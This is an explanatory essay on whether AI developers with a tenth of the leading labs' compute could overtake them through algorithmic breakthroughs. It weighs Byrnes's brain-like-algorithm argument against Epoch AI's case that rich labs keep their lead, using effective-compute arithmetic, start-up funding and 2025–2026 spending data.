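# Whether Algorithmic Breakthroughs Let Compute-Poor AI Developers Overtake Resource-Rich Labs

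## What it would take to overtake a lab with ten times the compute

The model behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the function predicts its training data well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers call the computation used to build or run a model *compute* and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

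A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have far more compute than anyone else. Some researchers think a *compute-poor* developer, one with roughly a tenth or less of the leading labs' compute, could overtake its *compute-rich* rivals by finding a better method. Others think the rich labs will stay ahead whatever the poor ones find. The answer affects how suddenly AI capabilities could jump and whether governments need to monitor more than the biggest data centers.

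### Ovens and recipes

A lab with ten times the compute of a rival can do larger training runs, try more experiments in the same time and serve more users.

A lab with more compute can do larger training runs. Increasing training compute, the compute used in the run that produces a model, improves capability fairly predictably. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute.

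Trying out recipes costs more than most outsiders assume. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6 percent of it on final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data generation and models that were never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12.3 and 22.6 percent. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the split in FLOP is probably less lopsided.

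A lab also needs chips to serve its chatbot's users and to run the copies of its models that work on its own research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users.

An *algorithmic advance* in AI is a change of architecture, training method or recipe that gives the same capability for less compute, or a capability that nobody had before. The first kind is like a bakery recipe that gives the same loaf in a third of the oven time. Epoch AI's examples include the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word after another, to transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. They also include better filtering of training data and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

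### Putting both in one unit

To ask whether a good recipe can beat ten ovens, one needs a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*. Train a model with the new method on an amount of compute C and record its score. Then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need for the same score. The gain is the ratio:

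$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

If the old method needs five times as much compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. The gain depends on the test used to compare them. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's technique for training a model on human examples and preferences, produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tests. A claim that a method is "worth 30x" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

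Measuring the gain from a new method may also require accounting for the size of the run, because some advances are worth more on larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore expresses the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single number is enough until we return to this complication.

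*Effective compute* follows directly:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{compute-equivalent gain}$$

with the gain always taken over the same fixed reference method. The idea goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much compute it would have taken to reach 2018's results by scaling up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but nothing cleverer. The largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold in those years. Effective compute, by their estimate, had grown 7.5 million-fold, which means that each operation was doing about 25 times as much.

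Effective compute can be misleading when applied to *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can bring a small model up to a known level with very little compute, which looks like a huge compute-equivalent gain. But as Epoch AI points out, the gain comes from the larger model that already exists. Distillation doesn't give a lab access to a level that no model has reached.

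### Affording, catching up, overtaking

People on both sides of this dispute tend to run three outcomes together.

The weakest form of catching up is being able to afford what was once out of reach. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives these figures and distinguishes two effects of such a fall in price. The *access effect* is that a student can now train what only a funded group could train before. The *performance effect* is that anyone who still has $1,000 now gets something better for it. The same improvement produces both effects, so being able to train the classifier doesn't show that the student has gained on better-funded developers.

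*Catching up* means reaching a level of capability that the leader reached earlier, and it happens often. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. In October, its *Open-weight models* page put the delay at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Many open-weight developers are compute-poor, though the two groups are not identical.

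*Overtaking* means having the most capable system while the former leader is still trying to lead. This excludes cases where the leader runs out of money or decides to sell cheap models instead of strong ones, because then no one has beaten it. A follower that matches the leader four months later has not overtaken it, and neither has one that cuts the delay to four weeks.

### The advance has to help one side more

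Suppose a compute-poor lab discovers and publishes a method that triples what each unit of compute can do, and every lab adopts it. Effective compute triples for both the poor lab and the rich lab, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the whole question depend on whether both sides benefit equally from a new method, because if they do, a tenfold gap remains.

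In symbols, let the rich lab have compute C_r and methods with gain g_r, and the poor lab C_p and g_p. The poor lab has more effective compute only if

$$\frac{g_p}{g_r} > \frac{C_r}{C_p}$$

Everything both labs know cancels out of the left-hand side, leaving only the poor lab's private advantage. To overtake a rival with ten times the compute, that advantage has to exceed 10.

The rich lab may also have secrets. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the rich lab's unpublished methods make its compute twice as effective, the poor lab's own methods must make its compute more than 20 times as effective to overtake it.

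Epoch AI says a compute-poor lab can copy the leaders' methods, train on the outputs of their models, or invent things faster than they do. Only the third option gives it a shot at first place. The other two mainly help it catch up, but catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. If the leader has ten times the compute and a secret method worth another 2x, a lab that matches that method needs a 10x advance of its own instead of a 20x one.

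### Two labs, with numbers

In this example, a rich lab has 10 units of compute for a training run and a poor lab has 1. The gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Both labs start with the same methods, and then the poor lab finds a better one.

| Situation | Rich lab's effective compute | Poor lab's effective compute | Who leads |
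|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 10 | 1 | Rich lab, by 10x |
| Poor lab has a private 3x advance | 10 | 3 | Rich lab, by 3.3x |
| Poor lab has a private 30x advance | 10 | 30 | Poor lab, by 3x |
| Rich lab has copied the 3x advance | 30 | 3 | Rich lab, by 10x |
| Rich lab has copied the 30x advance | 300 | 30 | Rich lab, by 10x |

Advances of both sizes are plausible. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested on small transformers were worth less than 2x, so a 3x gain would be a very good result. They estimate by extrapolation that the step from LSTMs to transformers was worth about 77x at 2017 levels of compute.

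The 3x advance shortens the poor lab's delay but leaves it behind the rich lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If the rich lab's training runs have grown at that pace, and nothing else has changed, it passed the 1-unit mark about 20 months ago and the 3-unit mark about 10 months ago, so the private advance has halved the delay. Shared advances shorten it too. If everyone's methods also improve threefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's effective compute trails by only 11 months, even without a private advance. A delay of months is therefore compatible with a tenfold gap that has not narrowed.

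With the 30x advance, the poor lab overtakes the rich lab for six months, assuming that a training run takes three months and that the rich lab needs three months to work out the new method once it has seen the result. The poor lab starts its run at month 0 and releases its model at month 3. The rich lab understands the method at month 6, starts a full run, and at month 9 has a model with 300 units of effective compute, compared with the poor lab's 30.

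Six months is a generous estimate of the poor lab's lead, because the rich lab can catch up well before it finishes a full training run. With the new method, matching the poor lab's model takes 1 unit of compute, and the rich lab uses 10 units in three months, so it needs about nine days if it can spread the work across all its chips. That cuts the lead to a little over three months. If the method leaks on the day the poor lab starts training, because a researcher changes jobs or talks about it, the rich lab is ready to start its own training at month 3, just as the poor lab's model comes out, and the lead could last nine days.

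Three months may be a fair guess for how long copying takes. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1, the first one, and Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic took only about two weeks to copy it. Slower training runs would help the poor lab. Epoch AI estimates that the longest run worth doing is about 8.6 months. If the rich lab's full run took that long, its 300-unit model would arrive almost a year after the poor lab's release, though the rich lab could still match the poor lab's model much sooner with a short run.

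To stay in front after that, the poor lab needs a second private advance, again worth more than 10x, and then a third. Or it needs to use its lead to get further ahead. With the best system in the world, it can raise money to buy chips, and it can set copies of that system to look for the next advance. Much of the disagreement is about whether a few months is long enough for either.

### Where people stand

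In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks a small team can win. He expects someone to find a brain-like learning algorithm that reaches human-level ability with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022, and he thinks very little further work would then lead to superintelligence.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI expects the richest labs to keep their lead because they can test more ideas, probably employ the best researchers, and can copy rivals' advances just as rivals can copy theirs. It does not rule out a breakthrough that ends that lead.

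The third view is that followers catch up without overtaking. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so steeply that developers on a fixed budget end up close behind the leaders. Under the scaling law it uses, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining avoidable error, and that remainder shrinks as methods improve.

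Epoch AI and the *Meek Models* paper agree that the poor lab probably never overtakes the rich one. They differ over whether the rich lab's lead remains worth having, which may depend on what the user needs. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. Because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, the cheaper model eventually serves this engineer almost as well as the expensive one. The other wants to hand over increasingly long tasks, for which the expensive model remains better.

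The disagreement with Byrnes is different because it depends on facts that the example assumed. The example assumed that the lab with 1 unit could find a 30x advance, but finding one may take more experiments than such a lab can run. It also assumed that the advance would be worth the same to both labs and that copying it would take three months. The biggest assumption was that an advance of 30x, or 1,000x, is still to be found. The main reason to think so is that the human brain seems to learn with far less than today's models need.

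## The case that a small team with a new method could win

Byrnes's argument begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which people use to see, speak, plan and reason. It consists of roughly 100 million copies of nearly the same small circuit, each with about six layers of cells. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes takes this sameness as a sign that the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns from whatever input it receives. With no change to their brain design, people invented farming, science and rocket ships, none of which has much to do with survival on the African savannah. So at least one algorithm exists that can do things Byrnes thinks no language model ever will, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no outside help.

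The algorithm also has to be fairly compact, because it must fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits a letter, and only part of that concerns the brain. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, too many for the genome to list, so the genome can only specify how the brain grows and learns. Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and he calls what remains to be found a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

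The chimpanzee comparison can also support the case for compute-rich labs. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and if the algorithm barely changed, size may explain much of the difference in ability. A compact algorithm may also be hard to find. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* guesses that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to develop them.

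Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the cortex do. Byrnes argues that anyone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program that does everything the cortex does. The existing simulations are toys with no practical use, so he concludes that the algorithm remains undiscovered after decades of work and billions of dollars. This test is severe, because a theory could be mostly right and still fail it, so failure gives little idea of how close anyone is.

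### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes considers the objection that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now because it would make so much money. He associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Byrnes partly agrees, conceding that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely arrive in a sudden leap that people could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo bat", a baseball bat with more of its wood where the ball tends to hit.

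The suitcase and the bat are weak evidence for Byrnes's argument, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on better suitcases. His example of nuclear chain reactions is closer to AI. They required advances in physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI may likewise require some insight that nobody can identify yet.

He also compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame, nobody had proved it when Byrnes was writing in June 2025. He thought companies might have solved it if they had spent billions on it, as they had on AI, but not necessarily. Nor did he think its difficulty meant that the proof must be extraordinarily intricate, because many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

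Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Part of the analogy still holds. The hypothesis went 167 years without a proof, but that didn't show that no proof existed. The lack of a better learning algorithm is equally weak evidence that none exists, and the brain is a working example of one, which mathematicians never had for their proof.

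The rest of the analogy now counts against Byrnes. The proof came from one of the richest labs, with the help of a large language model, after the industry had spent many billions on such models, which is close to what his imagined objector predicted. Byrnes had also expected language models to help find the next learning algorithm only as a search engine or a code library might. Claude did more than this for Alpöge. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

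It is harder to say whether the proof is elegant in hindsight. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days after the first release, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) discusses it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean proofs run much longer than proofs written for people, so this one may contain a short idea.

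Lean can check a finished proof automatically, but the only sure way to find out whether a learning algorithm reaches human ability is to train it. This difference helps Byrnes's case, because language models could be superb at finding proofs and much slower at finding learning algorithms. Still, anyone who uses the Riemann hypothesis as a model of a hidden insight now has to accept that a rich lab found this one.

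### Language models as the wrong kind of algorithm

More compute won't close the gap, in Byrnes's view, because large language models belong to the wrong class of algorithm. Their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, he argues. Imitation produces ability quickly but runs into a ceiling at about the level of existing human knowledge. Brains aren't limited in this way. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, whereas a language model trained on text with no grammar in it would not, Byrnes says, start producing grammar. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the children had each other to talk to.)

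He prefers to compare brain-like AI with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far past that level takes little extra work.

The central claim is that language models will never scale to superintelligence, and Byrnes says outright that he won't defend it in that essay. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the idea that these models are limited to existing human knowledge, since no proof was known before. Labs also no longer rely on imitation alone. They now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check, and this has helped a great deal in mathematics and coding.

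Byrnes restated the view in February 2026, saying that he should never have predicted a "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines haven't plateaued, because they keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will keep improving but will always be weaker than a brain in certain respects, and that they struggle more the further a problem is from anything in their training data. This is harder to refute than the prediction of a plateau, because a critic first has to know which respects matter. The Riemann proof is some evidence against it, but mathematics has a huge written record and proofs that a computer can check, while building a billion-dollar company has neither.

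Some critics have another reason to doubt that a far better algorithm remains to be found. Rivals to the transformer, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, roughly match its performance but don't substantially exceed it. A transformer looks back over all the earlier words each time it predicts the next one, while these rivals mostly keep a running summary of fixed size. The critics infer from the similar results that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale.

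That ought to discourage a small team whose only new idea is an architecture. It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's proposal, because the rival architectures share nearly everything else with the transformer. They learn to predict the next word of much the same text by gradient descent, the standard procedure that nudges each of a model's adjustable numbers to reduce its error. The bottleneck could be that shared way of learning, which Byrnes expects somebody to replace.

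Byrnes may also have picked the wrong part of the brain. The cortex may do roughly what a transformer does, building a predictive model of the world, and the important difference between brains and language models may lie in the structures beneath the cortex that help govern motivation and the choice of actions. If so, the next big advance might be something added to a language model. The rich labs would start ahead because they have the best language models, and a team that had abandoned language models would have discarded the useful part.

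### What the first working version would cost

Byrnes thinks progress toward brain-like AI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish their papers and code openly. Toy models cost very little to train. If ideas are the scarce resource, a lab with ten or a hundred times the compute has no great advantage in finding them. Byrnes also guesses that the finished algorithm could train on something like one gaming graphics card. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research, which is two years of work for fifteen people.

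Open publishing weakens the claim that a small team would win, because rich labs can read the same papers and benefit just as much. To win, the small team would have to take the last step in private and keep it secret until it finished the work, or the finished algorithm would have to need so little compute that a tenfold gap stopped mattering.

The reply under *Foom & Doom 1* disputes that second possibility, and it is a stronger objection than the claim that someone would already have found the algorithm. Its writer supposes that a much better algorithm exists but thinks the first version would probably be wasteful. It might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime of learning to match top human experts, and reducing that figure would take a while. The writer expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger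 cluster would train a clumsier system that could already automate large parts of AI research.

Who this would favor depends on the cost of compute. If a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute for it cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. A single training run using a thousand times as much would cost $200 million, which a university group could not afford. A start-up with $1 billion could pay for a few such runs if it bought nothing else. For OpenAI, one run would have been about 4 percent of what Denain and Wu estimate the company spent on research compute in 2024.

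AlphaZero supports Byrnes's argument less than he suggests. The same writer estimates that going from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play takes about 30 to 300 times more compute, which is small by the standards of AI progress but large for a team that has already spent its budget. The writer also expects developers to combine any new method with imitation of human text, since a hybrid would become useful sooner. That would again favor whoever already has a good language model.

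Byrnes responds to arguments of this kind by saying he can't see what would slow the new method down. If brain-like AI were good enough to look like a path to human-level ability, but then stayed short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, some obstacle would have to be holding it back. Neuroscientists have also written, by his count, 100,000 papers about the details of the brain, and he thinks AI researchers could quickly use those details once somebody understands the broad outline.

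In July 2026, Byrnes added to *Foom & Doom 1* the argument that a brain-like algorithm would not need a long series of small improvements like the one credited to language models. Many people believe that those improvements together cut the compute language models need by many orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks this account is somewhat misleading. He says that, to the extent it is true, the improvements came from features peculiar to language models, particularly their reliance on data and compute.

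He may be right, but there is no brain-like algorithm to examine, and the precedents are against him. The transformer was useful in 2017, and researchers have been reducing the compute it needs ever since. A big cluster would be decisive if the first version of the new algorithm used compute inefficiently, as first versions usually do.

### Who can afford to gamble

A small lab can have more reason than the leader to gamble on a radical method. Suppose the method has a 5 percent chance of a 30x gain and otherwise produces nothing usable. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can follow the standard recipe and be sure of finishing behind, or it can gamble and have a 5 percent chance of finishing first. If only first place matters, it should gamble. The leader is already ahead, and putting its main training run on the same method would mean a 95 percent chance of wasting the run.

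Nor does any particular small team have to be likely to succeed. If 20 labs each try a different method with a 5 percent chance, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

However, independence is a strong assumption. If the methods would all fail for the same reason, for instance because neuroscientists have yet to discover something essential, then 20 labs are hardly more likely to succeed than one.

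The weak point in this argument is that the leader can try a new method without risking its main training run. If it has ten times the small lab's compute, it can copy that lab's whole program with a tenth of its chips and use the rest for the standard recipe. Final training runs also take up only a small part of its research budget, which leaves room for experiments. So something other than a lack of compute must stop rich labs from taking these risks.

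The investor David Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, suggests that impatience and office politics discourage rich labs from pursuing new methods. He argues that a lab that puts compute first favors work that pays off in one or two years over bets that need five to ten, and that people inside large companies tend to back fashionable ideas over unpopular ones. Cahn's firm, Sequoia Capital, had invested in a start-up founded on this premise, so he has a financial interest in the argument, but it is still plausible. A researcher at a rich lab who wants a thousand chips for a strange idea has to compete with colleagues whose ideas will probably improve the next model. There are exceptions, though, and OpenAI's development of the first reasoning model is a major one.

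### The companies making the bet

Investors have put a lot of money behind the idea. Ben Spector, his brother Asher and Aidan Smith founded Flapping Airplanes, the start-up Cahn was writing about, in San Francisco in late 2025. Its name alludes to a more biological kind of machine intelligence. In January 2026 it raised $180 million in seed funding, the first money a start-up takes from investors, at a $1.5 billion valuation. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) describes its aim as solving AI's "data efficiency" problem with models that can learn without massive datasets.

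The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. To close that gap, it is considering new loss functions (the formulas that define what counts as an error during training) and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. These changes go well beyond swapping one architecture for another, so the fact that rival architectures have only matched the transformer is weaker evidence against the company's approach. Smith has acknowledged that radically different methods are sometimes just worse than existing ones.

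Better data efficiency would not automatically help a compute-poor lab. The compute for training a language model is roughly

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cut the text a thousandfold and the same model needs 6 × 10²¹, which a small lab can easily afford.

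That saving holds only if the new method does no more work per token than the old one. A method might learn more from a page by going over it a thousand times, which would save data but no compute. Such a method would be most useful to a lab that is short of text but has spare chips. Cahn himself says that data, not compute, is now the bottleneck. If he is right, the leaders may have more to gain from data efficiency than Flapping Airplanes does.

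In October 2026 the company, which had no product on sale, raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Asher Spector now described the thesis as a bet that demand for AI will outpace the supply of both chips and data. He said that getting even 10 percent more performance out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". Smith said the company had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips.

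The demonstration that helped raise the money was of this second kind. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes it as a framework for "megakernels". A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics chip, and a model normally calls a long series of them. A megakernel combines many kernels into one program, which cuts the time the chip loses between them. The company's framework could efficiently run a model and compute the adjustments for training it while also playing the video game Doom.

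This is skilled engineering, and it may make a good business. But it is weak evidence that a small team can overtake a large one, because the chip still runs the same kind of learning, only faster. A 10 percent gain is far below the tenfold private advantage that a compute-poor lab needs. The gain also might not stay private, because Flapping Airplanes plans to eventually sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies. If the leading labs bought it, they would get the same 10 percent gain on far more chips.

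The turn toward chip software may reflect how long the original idea will take. Byrnes guesses that the next kind of AI will arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025, and few start-ups can wait that long for their first revenue.

Other companies have made similar bets. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. The company he founded, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation. According to The Decoder, it was seeking up to $1 billion for new architectures that need far less training data. Tworek's move fits the argument from incentives, since OpenAI has far more compute than Core Automation could buy.

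Flourish, run by the Internet Explorer co-creator Thomas Reardon, is working on brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. It reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Its goal overlaps only partly with Byrnes's prediction, because a system can use less energy per calculation without needing fewer calculations to learn.

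These companies are poor only compared with the leading labs, and they could pay for large experiments that a university couldn't. Flapping Airplanes, AMI Labs and Flourish have together raised about $2.7 billion, if the report about Flourish is right. That money has to cover salaries as well as chips, probably for several years, and it is little more than half of what OpenAI spent on research compute alone in 2024.

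Flapping Airplanes also has backing from resource-rich companies. Its investors include Nvidia and GV, the venture capital arm of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. GV's stake doesn't entitle DeepMind to the start-up's methods, but Alphabet would profit if the small team found something that DeepMind had missed.

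## The case that the richest labs keep the lead

Flapping Airplanes and its investors are betting that new ideas will matter more than chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, agrees that a compute-poor lab can take the lead only by inventing new methods. But Ho sees no reason why poor labs should find them faster than rich ones, and thinks the opposite is more likely.

### What the money buys

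Ho grants that a shortage of chips forces a lab to be efficient and gives it more reason to gamble. But a rich lab can run more and larger experiments. Larger experiments matter because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one, and finding out requires testing it at several scales. If each test of a new idea has a 1 in 200 chance of turning up something important, a lab that can run 20 tests has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, while a lab that can run 200 has about a 63 percent chance.

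That example somewhat overstates the rich lab's advantage. The lab presumably tests its most promising ideas first, so its last 100 tests are less likely to succeed than its first 100. Together, ten small labs running 20 tests each would also match its total, as long as their tests didn't overlap. So the argument from experiments is stronger against any one small lab than against small labs as a group.

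Rich labs can also pay researchers more. Ho puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. At DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for getting strong results from limited compute, junior researchers earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for lower prices in China. Ho guesses that pay is part of why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

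Junior salaries are weak evidence about who makes breakthroughs, and a start-up with a billion dollars can match them. Hiring from rivals may matter more. Ho notes that rich labs often poach researchers, and a researcher who changes jobs knows what the old employer was working on. In the earlier example of two labs, a leak on the day the poor lab began training could cut the poor lab's lead to nine days.

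The recent record also favors the rich labs. Ho lists scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models built on the transformer, and all of them came from OpenAI or Google. A 2025 analysis by Ho and Arden Berg, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes, found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks.

Ho concedes that the inventors may not have needed all the compute they had, but still considers it significant that they worked at labs with so much of it. Ho also can't rule out another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, which may be the only recent advance big enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Reasoning models complicate the case for both sides. They show that advances of this size didn't stop with the transformer, and a small team's chances depend on such advances continuing. But they were developed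 by OpenAI, which was not a small team.

### The bitter lesson

The belief that compute beats cleverness has a longer history. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation win in the end, "by a large margin".

His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers treat the power of their computers as fixed over the few years of a typical project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people already know about the problem. That helps for a while, but far more computation soon becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it does better.

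Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Many of those researchers were dismayed.

Sutton's claim is about methods, so it doesn't show that the lab with the most chips wins. Computing prices fall for every lab, and a method that only Google can afford this year may be within a start-up's budget in three years. Reaching Ho's conclusion from Sutton's claim also requires assuming that the richest lab can use a compute-intensive method first and will keep buying chips as fast as everyone else. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the history of chess programs.

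"The Bitter Lesson" is consistent with AI still needing new algorithms. Deep search and the transformer are both algorithms. Sutton recommends that researchers stop building in the contents of minds, such as particular ways of thinking about space or objects, and build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

Byrnes's proposed cortex algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns whatever its input contains, fits that description well, so someone who accepts the bitter lesson could still expect Byrnes to be right. The lesson does count against small teams that hope to make up for a lack of chips by writing their own knowledge of grammar or physics into the program. It also suggests that a good new method would improve with more compute, and if so, the rich labs would want it badly.

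### How big the gap is in late 2026

Ho's conclusion depends on a tenfold gap in compute. Whether the gap is that large depends on what one counts.

The best public comparison uses figures that Epoch AI collected from financial documents from MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and from press reports about Anthropic. Anthropic's figures cover all of 2025, but MiniMax's cover nine months and Z.ai's cover six. The table therefore scales the Chinese figures up to a full year, assuming both companies kept spending at the same rate.

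| Compute spending, 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai | Anthropic's multiple of the other two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $4.1 billion | $189 million | $366 million | 7x |
| Serving users | $2.7 billion | $51 million | $18 million | 39x |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $240 million | $384 million | 11x |

Part of the gap in total compute comes from Anthropic having more customers to serve. The first row, which covers research and training, matters more for who invents what. The two Chinese companies together spent about a seventh as much as Anthropic on this work, but they compete with each other and don't pool their chips. Anthropic outspent Z.ai by about 11 to 1 and MiniMax by about 22 to 1.

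Research compute covers both experiments and the final training runs of released models, and the gap between rich and poor labs seems to be wider for experiments. By Denain and Wu's estimates, OpenAI's whole research compute budget in 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's over a slightly later period, but its spending on final training runs was only about 15 times as large. Compared with Z.ai, the two ratios were about 23 and 18. These rough estimates suggest that a poor lab spends what it can on the final run and has to cut back on experiments. If so, comparing only final training compute understates the poor labs' disadvantage in experiments, which matters most for Ho's argument.

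The gap has probably grown since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That was 58 percent of its revenue for the quarter, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

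No equally direct figures exist for the Chinese companies, but their accounts put an upper limit on their compute spending. Adding a company's losses to its revenue gives roughly what it spent. Based on the half-year results in 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $840 million in the first six months of 2026, or $420 million a quarter, including salaries and all other costs. Anthropic's compute bill alone was more than 20 times as large, and would still have been more than 10 times as large if both companies had doubled their spending over the summer.

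Spending figures slightly exaggerate the difference in compute, because Anthropic bought some of its compute under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The same filing lists about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*), so they can't easily fund a comparable expansion from sales.

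Chip counts avoid the problem of prices. Epoch AI converts the hardware each lab uses into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI lab. The uncertainty is large, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

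So the richest of these five had less than three times the compute of the poorest, and differences of that size don't determine who leads. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Anthropic was ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. Better methods can plausibly determine which lab leads when labs are this close in compute, and Ho's argument is consistent with that.

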